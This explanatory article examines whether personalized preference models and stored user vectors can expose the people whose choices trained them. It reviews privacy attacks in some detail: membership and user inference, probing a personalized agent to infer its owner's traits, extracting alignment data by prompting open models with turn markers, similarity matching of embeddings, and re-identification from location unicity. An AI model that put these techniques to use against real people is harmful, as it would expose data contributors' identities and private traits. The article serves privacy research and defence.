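# Can Personalized Preference Models Reveal Whose Data Trained Them?

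## What is a personalized preference model, and what could it give away about a person?

A personalized preference model learns what one person likes from their choices, ratings or demonstrations, so that an AI system can behave as that person would want. Most training on human preferences instead aims at the average of many people. Personalization raises a privacy question because a model that reproduces one person's taste well may also reveal whose taste it is.

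Suppose a company promotes its writing assistant by publishing a copy tuned to one real customer, with the name and account number removed. A former colleague of the customer asks it for a dinner suggestion, a condolence note and an opinion on the city's new tram line. The answers are all short, the dinner is vegetarian and the opinion is against the tram line, so the colleague guesses who the customer is. How reliable the guess is depends on how many people share that combination of traits, and on whether the answers reflect the customer's data or the company's defaults.

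Something similar has happened with plain ratings. In *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) studied the anonymized film ratings of 500,000 Netflix subscribers. Using the Internet Movie Database as background knowledge, they found the records of known people and their apparent political preferences. But they had the ratings themselves, while a model contains only what it learned from such data, so it is much less obvious that anyone could identify a person from it.

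### How choices become a model

The usual raw material is the preference comparison: a prompt, a response that a person chose, and a response that the person rejected. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the standard way of turning comparisons into numbers, the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each response a score r and puts the chance that a person prefers a to b at

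P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If a scores 2 and b scores 1, the difference is 1 and the chance is about 0.73. Scores of 12 and 11 also give 0.73, since only the difference counts. Equal scores give 0.5, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. An attacker therefore learns little about a person's taste from a single score, and needs to compare it with the score of another response to the same prompt.

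A reward model, which produces these scores, is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number. Training adjusts the model to reduce the penalty −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over all comparisons. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the person chose a and 1.31 if the person chose b, so a surprising choice moves the scores more than a predictable one. Lambert notes that developers usually make only one pass through the data to avoid overfitting. This also matters for privacy, because many tests for training data exploit overfitting.

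The policy, the model that answers prompts, can then be trained in two ways. One uses the reward model for reinforcement learning, commonly with proximal policy optimization (PPO). The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and PPO makes high-scoring responses more likely. PPO tries to maximize the average of r(x, y) over prompts x and responses y, minus β times the distance between the policy π and the reference model π_ref it started from. The distance penalty keeps the policy from drifting into odd text that happens to score well.

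The other route, which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced and which goes by the initials DPO, does without a separate reward model. It rests on a bit of algebra. The best possible policy for the PPO objective has a known form,

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) just makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x). Both responses in a comparison share a prompt, so the Z term cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other, and what remains is

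P(a preferred to b) = σ(β log[π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)] − β log[π(b|x)/π_ref(b|x)]).

The policy now does the reward model's job, and training fits it to the comparisons directly. Some arithmetic shows how large a mark this can leave. With β at 0.1, a predicted preference of 0.73 requires the odds of a against b to grow about 22,000-fold relative to the reference model. Spread over a few hundred words that is a slight change per word, but it attaches to two exact pieces of text. (It need not show up as a more probable chosen response. According to Lambert, DPO in practice reduces the probability of both responses, and of the rejected one by more.)

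Under PPO, by contrast, the comparisons affect the policy only through the reward model's scores. *Exposing Privacy Gaps* (Feng, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the key intuition for expecting DPO to expose its training comparisons more than PPO does.

### From the average rater to one person

Everything so far assumes that everybody has the same preferences. Li, Lipton and Liu (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, make this assumption explicit and prove that, when several people have judged the same comparison, the ordinary reward model learns the share of them who chose each response. If seven people in ten chose response a, the learned probability is 0.7 for everyone, including the three who chose the other response. To fix this, they add the user as a fourth entry in each comparison and learn a probability that depends on the user. Developers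 can store the user-specific part as a user vector, a short list of numbers that steers a shared model, or as an adapter, a small set of extra weights.

How much a person's choices reveal about them depends on the answers being compared. Ordinary datasets tend to pair a good answer with a worse one, and most people agree on which is better. For *PersonalLLM*, Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2025) instead collected eight answers from strong models to each of about 10,000 open-ended prompts, so that choices would depend more on taste than on quality. They simulated 1,000 users by mixing the scores of ten existing reward models in different proportions. A majority of these users preferred the same answer on only about half of the prompts. Real people may agree with each other more often than the simulated users do, or less often; Zollo and colleagues do not claim that the simulation faithfully represents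 human behavior.

A personalized model is designed to keep the ways a person differs from other people, most of which an average model discards. This raises a privacy concern because those differences are what a former colleague would recognize.

### Four things a model might disclose

People often use "the model leaks" for four different events, which call for different attacks and do different harm.

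Membership is the fact that a person contributed to the training data. In *SoK*, a survey of privacy attacks on machine learning by Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022), the target can be either one record or a person who may have supplied several. Membership inference is deciding whether a particular record was in the training data. User inference is deciding whether a person contributed, without needing the exact records. Either can do harm without revealing the data itself. Salem and colleagues give the example of a hospital that trains a model on the records of patients with an infectious disease. Anyone who learns that a man's record was included learns that he was infected. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, makes the same point about studies of rare diseases. The same would apply to a preference model if an addiction clinic tuned a chatbot on its own patients' ratings, even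 if the ratings concerned only tone. Membership reveals very little if the contributors are just any users who clicked a thumbs-up.

Re-identification links an unnamed record, profile or model to a named person. In a model trained on thousands of people, this differs from membership, which is whether someone contributed data, because knowing that a person contributed does not reveal which profile is theirs. The two are nearly the same when a model was tuned on a single customer's data, since showing that the customer contributed also shows whose model it is.

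Attribute disclosure means finding out what a person likes or is. The attacker may already know the person's name. In *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) consider a service provider who deals with somebody's AI agent and wants to learn about its owner. Their attack, UMPeek, begins with an ordinary request, such as finding a restaurant, without specifying a diet. If the agent skips the meat-heavy places, the attacker hypothesizes that the owner is vegetarian. The attacker repeats the request to see whether the choice recurs, then tries another task, such as catering, to check that the pattern isn't just a quirk of the restaurant request. An order full of meat would count against the hypothesis, unless the request had demanded meat. Across four benchmarks, UMPeek's recovery score was more than six times that of the strongest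 rival attack. The hidden information in these agents can be a written profile, a set of saved records or a learned vector, so the result applies only partly to trained preference models.

Extraction recovers the text that people supplied. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) prompted open-weight models with little more than the marker that opens a user's turn. Developers introduce such markers only in the later stages of training, and the models' output resembled the data from those stages and sometimes copied it. One arithmetic question generated by the model OLMo 2 differed from a real training item mainly in its wrong multiple-choice options. The pair scored 0.70 on a letter-by-letter comparison, below the usual 0.9 threshold for a copy, but 0.99 on a comparison by meaning. Barbero and colleagues estimate that letter matching misses at least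 nine copies in ten. Their method needs control over the raw markers, which closed models do not normally allow.

Extraction is also less of a concern for preference comparisons than for, say, private emails, because a model has usually written both responses and the person has added only the choice between them and perhaps the prompt. Feng and colleagues therefore distinguish an attack on a prompt with one response from an attack on the whole comparison, which includes the choice.

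An assistant can also leak information that was never in its training data. In *Privacy in Personalized AI Is a System Property*, Salha-Galvan and Xu (2026) describe an assistant whose model was never trained on the user's private data, but which reads the user's calendar and mentions a medical appointment. Other leaks of this kind appear only when an observer combines several answers that are harmless individually. Protections on training do not prevent these leaks. Differential privacy, for example, mathematically limits how much a result can change when one unit of data is added or removed. A developer can train a model under such a limit and still give the assistant access to a calendar, so Salha-Galvan and Xu want to separate the claim "the model is differentially private" from the claim "the system protects the user's privacy".

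### What the attacker has to work with

An attacker with the least access sees only the model's answers. Some interfaces also give numbers, such as the probability of each word or a reward model's score, which help when attacking a model trained with DPO because DPO leaves traces in the probabilities. Salem and colleagues call both cases black-box access, meaning that the attacker sends inputs and sees outputs. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights, as a customer does when a company installs the model on the customer's device. An attacker could also target the user vector that a personalized system stores, and might steal it from a database without getting the model that uses it.

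How much more an attacker learns from greater access to a model depends on how they use that access. Rane (2026), in *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes*, trained 36 adapters for one small language model on 18 public datasets from five fields, including medicine, code and fiction. A classifier then predicted the field of adapters trained on datasets it had not seen. Its accuracy was 42% using statistics of the weights, 61% using the model's internal activations, 64% using its outputs, and also 64% using only generated text without probabilities, compared with 20% for guessing. The prompts were deliberately bland ("Describe your morning routine"), so the field was detectable even in answers that had no reason to mention it.

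The low figure for weights probably reflects crude statistics, as Rane suggests. Anyone who has the weights can also run the model and read its answers. The sample is small, and the result for weights is consistent with chance once the analysis accounts for adapters that share a dataset. Telling medicine from code is also a far coarser distinction than telling one person from another.

The nearest evidence on stored vectors comes from recommender systems. *Encoded but Exposed* (2026) tested vectors that language models compute from descriptions of items. A simple similarity measure was often enough to identify the item a vector stood for, and combining those similarities with a few known interactions could help re-identify users. The leak was worst where the attacker's information overlapped with what the vector encoded. These vectors represented items rather than people, but a user vector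 would plausibly be open to the same kind of matching.

That overlap is an example of auxiliary information, which is whatever the attacker already knows about a candidate, the person under suspicion. Attacks differ in how much of it they need. Membership inference requires the suspected record itself, and most attacks also need similar data to train comparison models. User inference can work with other samples of the person's writing or choices. Re-identification requires a list of candidates and some knowledge of each one's tastes, which the former colleague has and a stranger would have to collect. UMPeek starts with no information about the user. Extraction can produce text without any, but recognizing that the text is a copy does require information. Barbero and colleagues could count copies only because they chose models whose developers had published the training data.

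### Telling a good attack from a lucky one

Most membership inference attacks give each candidate a score, with higher scores for those who look more like contributors. Researchers usually summarize an attack's performance with AUROC, the chance that a random contributor scores above a random non-contributor. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1.

AUROC averages over everyone, so it can hide serious harm to a few people. Suppose an attack is tested on 1,000 contributors and 1,000 non-contributors, and it recognizes 50 of the contributors with certainty but scores everyone else at random. Its AUROC is 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.525, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. But if the threshold is set so high that the attack wrongly flags only one of the 1,000 non-contributors, a false positive rate of 0.1%, it still correctly flags about 5% of contributors. Guessing would have a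 true positive rate of only 0.1%.

Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, argued for reporting this figure and gave a good example of why. A simple and popular attack on an image classifier was right 60% of the time on average, but only 48% of the time, worse than chance, on the 1% of images it rated most likely to be training data. It beat chance overall only by identifying images that the classifier had not trained on, which does not reveal whose data was used.

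A low false positive rate does not establish that a particular accusation is correct either. If the same 1,000 contributors were mixed with a million outsiders, a rate of 0.1% would produce 1,000 wrong names and about 50 right ones. The former colleague, choosing among five acquaintances, has far better odds, provided the customer is one of them.

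## How is one person's taste stored in a model?

Most designs share nearly everything across customers and keep a small personal part for each one, because training a separate assistant for every customer is expensive and most customers supply too little data for it. What a thief or a curious outsider could learn depends on how much information the personal part contains, where the developer stores it, and whether it can be interpreted without the rest of the model.

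### Where the personal part sits

In P-RLHF (personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback), the framework that Li and colleagues proposed, each person gets a user vector e_u = e_0 + o_u. Everyone shares e_0, and the offset o_u belongs to one person. The model places e_u in front of the text as if it were an extra word, a technique called soft prompting, so everything it computes afterwards can depend on the user. To train a reward model this way, the developer minimizes a mixture of two penalties for each comparison:

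−α log σ(r(x, a, u) − r(x, b, u)) − (1 − α) log σ(r(x, a, u_0) − r(x, b, u_0)).

Here a is the chosen response, b is the rejected one, and u_0 is an unknown user. The first term fits the choice as this person's, and the second fits the same choice without identifying the person. The DPO version replaces r with β log[π(y|x, u)/π_ref(y|x)], which produces a policy directly.

A contributor therefore leaves traces in both the offset and the shared model, and deleting the offset leaves those in the model. A thief who steals the table of user vectors needs the model to use them. With both, the thief can work out which of two responses any customer in the table would probably prefer, on any subject.

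Another design moves the personal part out of the network altogether. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, write the reward as

r_u(x, y) = ⟨θ_u, φ(x, y)⟩,

which means multiplying each feature of a response by the weight that person u gives it, and adding up. The function φ, which computes the features, is the same for everyone, and the developer fits it on all the comparisons together. The weight vector θ_u is the personal part. To add a newcomer, the developer freezes φ and fits only a new θ. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) reports doing this with a few dozen ranked pairs. Anyone who holds both θ_u and φ can read the vector as a list of tastes if the features have recognizable meanings. If they don't, scoring some test responses does the same job.

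For people with too few comparisons even for that, Park and colleagues train one reward model per cluster of similar people. A copy of the model then reveals the cluster's taste, while a separate list records who belongs to each cluster. Larger clusters hide individual taste better, and a cluster of one is a personal model. Li and colleagues also have a softer version, in which each user vector is a weighted mixture of a few shared vectors and only the weights are personal.

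At the other extreme, the developer trains an adapter or a whole model for each person. *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (2025) splits each adapter into one matrix that everyone shares and one specific to the person. A fully tuned copy needs no separate table, so anyone who gets the file can immediately run a model of one customer's preferences and might try to match it to a candidate. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026), which models how individual annotators explain their labels, warns that repeated behavior may reflect sensitive demographic, cultural or ideological patterns, and warns against using such models to infer private attributes.

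The last design leaves the model's weights unchanged and puts information about the user in the prompt. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,500 people rated chatbots' answers. GPT-4o condensed each person's demographics, stated preferences and rated conversations into a short profile, which was then added to the model's instructions. These instructions averaged 581 tokens, compared with 10 for the learned user vectors in the same experiment. The information about the person is in the profile, in plain English, so a copy of the model alone exposes nothing about them. A retrieval system has to store the actual records, because it looks up a user's most relevant past comparisons and pastes them into the prompt. But if the developer has never trained on those records, deleting them leaves no trace of them in the model.

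### Two people, four comparisons each

Suppose φ has only two features, brevity and formality, and Ana and Ben each judge the same four pairs of responses.

| Pair | Response a, compared with b | Difference (brevity, formality) | Ana chooses | Ben chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shorter | (1, 0) | a | b |
| 2 | More formal | (0, 1) | a | a |
| 3 | Shorter and more formal | (1, 1) | a | a |
| 4 | Shorter and less formal | (1, −1) | a | b |

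*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) points out that once the features are fixed, finding a person's weights is a logistic regression. For each comparison, let d be the features of the chosen response minus those of the rejected one. The person's weights are the θ that minimizes the sum of −log σ(θ · d) plus a penalty on large weights, here half the squared length of θ. Without the penalty, Ana's weights would grow forever, because her four choices are perfectly consistent and larger weights would always fit them a little better.

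Ana's and Ben's θ both start at (0, 0), where the model gives every choice a probability of 0.5. Each comparison then pushes θ in the direction of its difference d, with a strength equal to one minus the probability the model gave to the person's choice, which is 0.5 at the start. Ana's four differences are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1). They add up to (3, 1), so her first push is toward (1.5, 0.5). The sign of d flips when Ben chooses b, so his differences are (−1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (−1, 1). They add up to (−1, 3), so his first push is toward (−0.5, 1.5).

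As the predictions improve, the pushes weaken, and the fit settles where they balance the penalty, at about (0.88, 0.30) for Ana and (−0.30, 0.88) for Ben. Ana mainly prefers brevity and slightly prefers formality, while Ben mainly prefers formality and slightly prefers longer answers. If a new response is two units shorter than its rival and one unit less formal, the model predicts that Ana would choose it with a probability of about 0.8 and Ben with a probability of about 0.2.

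### When two vectors cannot be told apart

Ana and Ben agreed on pairs 2 and 3. If the developer had shown them only those two pairs, the fit would have given them the same vector, even though they disagree about length. Fitted vectors reflect a difference between two people's tastes only if the comparisons tested it and the features can express it. If Ana and Ben also disagree about jokes, and φ has no feature for jokes, that disagreement won't appear in their weights.

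Noise matters just as much when there is so little data. Suppose Ana is distracted and picks the longer response in pair 1. Her fitted vector changes from (0.88, 0.30) to (0.29, 0.29). One changed answer out of four shifts it by nearly half the distance between her original vector and Ben's. An attacker who compared her stored vector with one fitted to her choices on another day could easily conclude that they came from different people.

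A model's design can also rule out differences between people in advance. *LoRe* (2025) uses shared features with a weight vector per person, but requires the weights to be non-negative and to add up to 1. With a single feature, everyone's weight is 1, so the model treats everyone as identical. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) shows this effect on synthetic users built to disagree. With one feature, LoRe predicted 51% of new choices correctly, while the paper's own method, which allows negative weights, reached 89%. With two features, LoRe caught up because it could use one for liking something and the other for disliking it.

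Someone who steals only the weights faces another problem. Eldagla and colleagues note that a developer can transform the features with any invertible matrix, apply the reverse transformation to everybody's weights, and leave every prediction unchanged. In the simplest case, the developer lists the features in another order, and Ana's weights become (0.30, 0.88). Apart from a minus sign, these look very much like Ben's weights, although Ana's preferences haven't changed. An attacker therefore can't link a customer across two companies by comparing the stored numbers directly. Comparing the scores that the two vectors give to the same responses would work, but the attacker would need both companies' features.

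Eldagla and colleagues tested how often matching would succeed with a reasonable amount of data, using the synthetic users, whose true preferences they knew. They counted a match when a person's fitted direction was closer to that person's true direction than to anyone else's. Their method did much better than chance but still matched about half of the users to the wrong person. The conditions were favorable, because the simulated users had strong preferences and never contradicted themselves.

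### How much of a person preference data hold

*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) first measured whether the people in three datasets disagreed with one another, then compared eight methods on those datasets.

| Dataset | "Users" | Comparisons with any disagreement | Comparisons where at least 30% oppose the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 6 synthetic personas with opposing preferences | 100% | 98% |
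| Reddit TL;DR (summaries of posts) | 5 human annotators | 49% | 27% |
| PersonalLLM | 8 reward models standing in for people | 87% | 16% |

When users disagreed strongly, the choice of method made a difference of up to 36%. The reward model from P-RLHF did best overall, beating a separate model per person by up to 6%, because it could also learn from other users' choices. But on Reddit TL;DR, the only one of the three with human choices, every method except retrieval performed about the same as an ordinary reward model. (Retrieval was close to guessing everywhere, which Dong and colleagues put down to the small language model they used.)

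Li and colleagues had reported a gain on the same summaries. They trained on 23,292 comparisons from the ten most active annotators, and the personalized reward model predicted those annotators' new choices with 61.72% accuracy, against 60.27% for the ordinary one, a gain of 1.45 points. Accuracy rose by the same amount, from 59.20% to 60.65%, on annotators the model had never seen and had no personal offset for. The whole gain could therefore have come from better shared training rather than from the user vectors. When Li and colleagues dropped the part of the penalty that doesn't depend on the annotator's identity, the personalized model did worse than the ordinary one.

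Synthetic users also make these methods look better than they are, because their preferences never change. Dong and colleagues doubt that human consistency exceeds 0.9, but Reddit TL;DR has no repeated judgments to check this against. PRISM-X gives a rough idea of how consistent people are. Its participants rated and ranked the same four models in the same session, and the two measures agreed on a favorite only 68.8% of the time. No model can predict a person's choices more reliably than the person makes them, so personal information can improve on a good shared model only up to the limit set by the person's own consistency.

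Dong and colleagues tested new users on PersonalLLM with 30, 100 and 300 comparisons each. A method trained in advance to generalize from a few examples came close to a separate model trained on all of the new user's data, roughly 100,000 comparisons. Using the model of the most similar existing user was barely better than using the ordinary reward model. One of the eight simulated users agreed with the majority only 33% of the time. The ordinary model failed for this user but a separate model worked, so the personal part of a model has to store the most for users with unusual tastes.

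Results on real people are weaker. Eldagla and colleagues applied their method to PRISM and to a sample from Community Alignment (*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, 2025), with 3,603 annotators in five countries and a median of 67 comparisons each. The method splits each person's weights into a shared part and a personal deviation. On Community Alignment, setting every deviation to zero changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point, and keeping only people with at least 250 comparisons didn't change this result. On PRISM too, a person's own fitted direction predicted their choices no better than another person's.

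Eldagla and colleagues checked whether the method was too weak to find anything by planting an artificial preference in the PRISM data, with half of the users for it and half against. Accuracy rose from 54% to 83%, so the method would have detected a strong preference of that form. It might still miss fainter tastes, or tastes that their features do not capture.

They also found that some earlier, better results came from a bug. LoRe's published code had formatted every rejected response as a programming list, with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could identify the preferred response from the punctuation. When both responses were formatted the same way, accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%.

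PRISM-X is the best evidence that learned vectors hold real, lasting information about a person's taste. Two years after the original study, 530 of its participants returned and talked to four models without knowing which was which. After one response from each, they preferred the model with their own user vector 31.8% of the time, the model trained on everyone's pooled preferences 28.5%, the untuned model 22.0%, and the model that read a written description of them 17.7%. On a 100-point scale, the model with the personal vector scored 1.46 points higher than the pooled model. This advantage is small and did not show up reliably in the final rankings. Most of the improvement over the untuned model came from training on human feedback in general, rather than from personalization.

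Newer benchmarks try to separate taste from quality more cleanly. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,830 questions, each with a list of what the person asking wanted covered. For each question, Gemini-3-Flash wrote one answer that followed the list and one that avoided it. Human graders gave the answers that avoided the list between 4.3 and 4.7 out of 5 for general quality, but only about 1.5 for meeting the person's wishes. The best score by any reward model in any subject area was 75.94%, from Gemini-3-Flash, which had also written the answers.

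The general-purpose models saw nothing about the user, so their above-chance scores don't measure stored personal information. They beat chance because personal wishes overlap with what most people want, and perhaps because the chosen answers were also rated slightly better in general. The reward models that Ma and colleagues fine-tuned for personalization scored between 49% and 68%. They had only one question per user, which is very little to learn a taste from.

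Any accuracy beyond that of the best shared model has to come from information about the person, whether it is stored in a vector, an adapter or a profile. An assistant that works noticeably better for one customer than for others stores information about that customer. Few comparisons, noisy choices and coarse clusters all limit how much information it can store, and most public datasets of human choices seem to have these limits.

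A vector that predicts poorly can still be a privacy risk. In the same Community Alignment experiments, LoRe reproduced 99.5% of the choices it had trained on but predicted only 61% of new ones. Its features and weights had memorized the comparisons without learning much about the people. An attacker could learn little about anyone's taste from them, but membership inference exploits this kind of overfitting.

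### The records behind the vectors

A user vector compresses records that someone still holds, and in research those records are often public. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and 68,371 ratings. A pseudonymous ID links each rating to a survey that asked for the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, employment, marital status, and countries of birth and residence, any of which they could decline to give. Participants also described their values in their own words and wrote a short instruction for how an AI should behave. They then talked with the models about subjects such as abortion, religion, disputes at work and intimate relationships.

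Some of the national samples are small. Britain and the United States each have a census-matched group of about 300, which leaves some 900 people for 33 other national studies, or about 27 per study. Religion, age and marital status could quickly narrow down a group of 27.

The PRISM team took the usual precautions of asking for consent, telling participants not to give names or addresses, searching the text for personal details, and banning re-identification in the terms of use. It also states that a risk of deanonymization remains. The free text is probably the weakest point, now that *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) has shown that language models can link pseudonymous writing to people at scale. PRISM-X also depended on matching 530 returning participants to their old IDs, with their consent, so IDs could still be linked to people two years later.

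To avoid this, a developer might discard the text and keep only vectors computed from it. The similarity attack in *Encoded but Exposed*, the October 2026 recommender study, measures how much this hides. The attacker runs the public language model that produced the vectors on a catalogue of known films or books, then ranks them by similarity to each untitled vector. The score is the average of one divided by the rank of the correct item, so always ranking it first gives 1 and always ranking it second gives 0.5. Random guessing among 1,000 candidates would score below 0.01.

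With 1,000 films whose vectors came from titles and plot descriptions, an attacker who knew only the titles scored 0.95 to 1.00, depending on the language model. When the vectors came from plots alone, the scores were 0.78 to 0.92. Scores for books were lower, at 0.73 to 0.95 with titles included and 0.45 to 0.69 without. Increasing the number of films to 5,000 barely helped hide them. Rewriting the plots to remove names and other giveaways cut the score for films to between 0.06 and 0.17 when the attacker knew only the titles, but an attacker with their own plot descriptions still scored 0.32 to 0.51. The rewriting also made the recommendations worse.

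To identify a person, the attacker starts with a few films that the target is known to have rated and a table of ratings by unnamed users. For each unnamed user, the attacker matches every known film to the most similar vector among the films that user gave the same rating, then adds up the similarities. The user with the highest total is the best guess. The study found that a few ratings were often enough to pick out the right user, and that rewriting the plots gave substantial protection only against attackers who knew only the titles. Because the attack needs the table of ratings, it does not show that a user vector alone would identify its owner. But it suggests that replacing the text of old comparisons with vectors would not hide a stored preference history well.

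## How much behavior is enough to single out one person?

In the recommender study, a few known ratings were often enough to single out one user in the dataset. Researchers have measured this effect most thoroughly in phone location data, where a dataset can cover millions of people. They usually measure it by unicity, the share of people in a dataset who are the only match for a given number of points chosen at random from their own record. In location data, a point is a place and a time, such as one phone mast between 8 and 9 on a Monday morning.

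Suppose an attacker knows three places and times a woman used her phone, and her nameless record is in a dataset of phone locations. About 2,000 phones, including hers, used the mast near a station at the first of those times. Forty of them also used the mast near the hospital on Wednesday afternoon. Only one of those forty was in a certain suburb on Saturday night, so three ordinary points are enough to single out her record.

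Computing unicity exactly would mean checking every set of points for every person, and a record of 1,000 points contains about 41 billion sets of four. Researchers therefore estimate it by sampling. They pick a person at random, draw four random points from that person's record, and count how many records in the dataset contain all four. If only one does, the person counts as unique. They repeat this for many people, and the estimate is the share who are unique. With 10,000 draws, an estimate of 95% would be accurate to within about half a percentage point.

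### Four points

In the best-known result, from 2013, four approximate places and times were enough to single out 95% of 1.5 million people in 15 months of data, according to MIT Media Lab's summary, *The Privacy Bounds of Human Mobility*.

Others have since repeated the measurement elsewhere. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* (Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye, 2021) used three months of call records. *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2015) used 34 days of call records from Shenzhen, China. *How Tough Is Location Anonymization?* (Mishra, Cunche and Arcolezi, 2026) analyzed 75 days of GPS trajectories from Japan.

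| Study | People | Unique from one point | From two | From four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT Media Lab | 1.5 million | – | – | 95% |
| Farzanehfar and colleagues | 1 million | – | 69% | 98% |
| Yin and colleagues | 4.57 million | – | – | about 75% |
| Mishra and colleagues | 100,000 | about 13% | about 97% | about 100% |

Shenzhen is the outlier, probably mainly because many people there left very little data. Only 37% of the phone users made or received at least one call a day on average, compared with 80% in an earlier American study. Unicity levelled off near 80% even when the attacker knew more points. Among frequent callers, the three most-visited places singled out 49% in Shenzhen and 50% in the United States. Yin and colleagues also point to population density and lifestyle, which their data could not separate. Someone who has left only a few traces is hard to single out, and the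 same should hold for a contributor who has judged only a few responses.

Blurring the data gives only limited protection. When Yin and colleagues merged the masts into squares 2.8 kilometers wide, unicity from four points fell from 75% to 40%. With eight points it fell only from 80% to 64%, so an attacker could recover much of the lost precision by learning more points. The blurring also made the data worse for estimating traffic flows, their intended use.

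A real attacker is more likely to know a person's routine than a random set of points. In the Japanese data, home and work alone singled out about 68% of people, and adding a third frequently visited place raised this to about 91%. The publisher had tried to prevent such matching by replacing the map with an unlabelled grid and the dates with day numbers. Mishra and colleagues compared eight flips and rotations of the grid with population maps of Japan's ten largest cities and found an almost perfect match with Nagoya. The emperor's enthronement ceremony, a holiday that fell on a Tuesday, then helped them match the day numbers to dates.

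This matters for stored user vectors, whose coordinates can differ arbitrarily from one company to the next. Someone who steals a whole table of them also learns how the users are distributed, and in Nagoya the distribution of people was enough to recover the coordinates. Applying this result from maps to vectors is a guess, because a vector with many features can be transformed in far more ways than the eight that Mishra and colleagues had to try.

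Web browsing seems to be about as distinctive as movement. In *Browsing behavior exposes identities on the Web*, Oliveira, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that the list of a person's four most-visited domains was unique for 95% of 2,148 German internet users. More than 80% shared their top domain with somebody else, so most of the distinctiveness came from the combination. A tracker limited to the 100 most popular domains would still have found a unique top five for 82% of users. However, it is much easier to be unique among 2,148 people than among millions.

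### What happens in a whole country

Critics raised the same point about the phone studies. Khaled El Emam, a specialist in anonymizing health data, estimated that four points would single out only about 1% of people in a dataset of some 20 million. Farzanehfar and colleagues show that the method behind this figure gives the lowest estimate the data allow, because it assumes that every record is either unique or matches exactly one other. They tested the method on their own records, where two points singled out 86% of 200,000 people. From that result, the method predicts 30% for a million people, but the measured figure was about 70%.

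One forecast simulates people who each move among ten neighboring phone masts, with realistic calling hours and habits. In a simulated dataset of 60 million people, four points, each a place and time, singled out 93% of them.

They also give a lower bound that does not depend on the simulation. If q is the chance that a random stranger shares a person's four points, the chance that nobody else among N people does is (1 − q)^(N−1). This chance falls more and more slowly as N grows, and so does its average over everyone. The true curve must therefore stay above a straight line that continues the slope measured at a million people. At 60 million, that line is at 22% for four points and 87% for five. The true figure for four points is therefore between 22% and 100%, and confidence in the 93% depends on confidence in the simulated people. The lower bound assumes that the larger dataset is a bigger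 sample of the same population.

### Unique is not the same as named

An attacker may be unable to name the person behind a unique record. Attackers attach names by matching the nameless records with side information that includes names, such as social network posts, according to Fiore, Katsikouli and colleagues' survey *Privacy in trajectory micro-data publishing* (2019). Unicity measures how many facts would be enough to single out a person if the attacker had them, they were correct, and the person was in the dataset, so a figure of 95% does not mean that anyone has named 95% of the people.

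An attacker doesn't always need a unique match. Narayanan and Shmatikov, who studied the Netflix ratings, count it as a breach when the attacker finds any record very similar to the target's, because a near-copy reveals the same tastes. If the attacker's facts fit three records and all three show the same visits to a clinic, the attacker learns about the target's visits without needing to know which record is the target's.

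### Recognizing someone from a different month

A more serious objection for preference models is that unicity assumes the attacker's points are in the dataset. A phone record contains a point only when the phone was in use, so an attacker who saw the target at a café on Tuesday will usually find no matching entry. Similarly, the former colleague knows what the customer likes, but almost certainly didn't see the customer choose between responses.

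Tournier and de Montjoye (2022) removed this requirement in *Expanding the attack surface*. They used ten weeks of phone records as the nameless dataset and gave the attacker one target's records from the following five weeks. No points could match, so the attacker had to recognize the target by their habits.

First it turns each record into a profile, a set of histograms. One might show the share of a person's calls made at each mast, another the share in each part of the day. It then measures how far apart two histograms X and Y are by

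d(X, Y) = H(λX + (1 − λ)Y) − [λH(X) + (1 − λ)H(Y)],

where H is entropy, the unpredictability of a draw from the histogram, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. The formula gives the extra uncertainty that comes from mixing the two histograms. Two histograms from the same person should look alike, so mixing them should add very little.

Suppose the target made 70% of recent calls near one mast and 30% near another. An anonymous candidate's calls split 80–20 between the same masts. With λ at one half, mixing the two histograms adds about 0.01 bits of uncertainty. Mixing the target's histogram with that of a candidate whose calls split 20–80 adds about 0.19 bits, so that candidate is a much worse match. The real histograms have up to a few thousand bars.

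The attack adds up the distances for all the histograms, weighting each by how much it helps to tell people apart. Tournier and de Montjoye learned the weights, and each λ, from 10,000 people who were not in the test. They split each person's record into two periods and adjusted these values until the two halves were closer to each other than to the nearest stranger's record. The attacker guesses the candidate with the smallest total distance. The larger the lead over the second-best candidate, the more the guess can be trusted.

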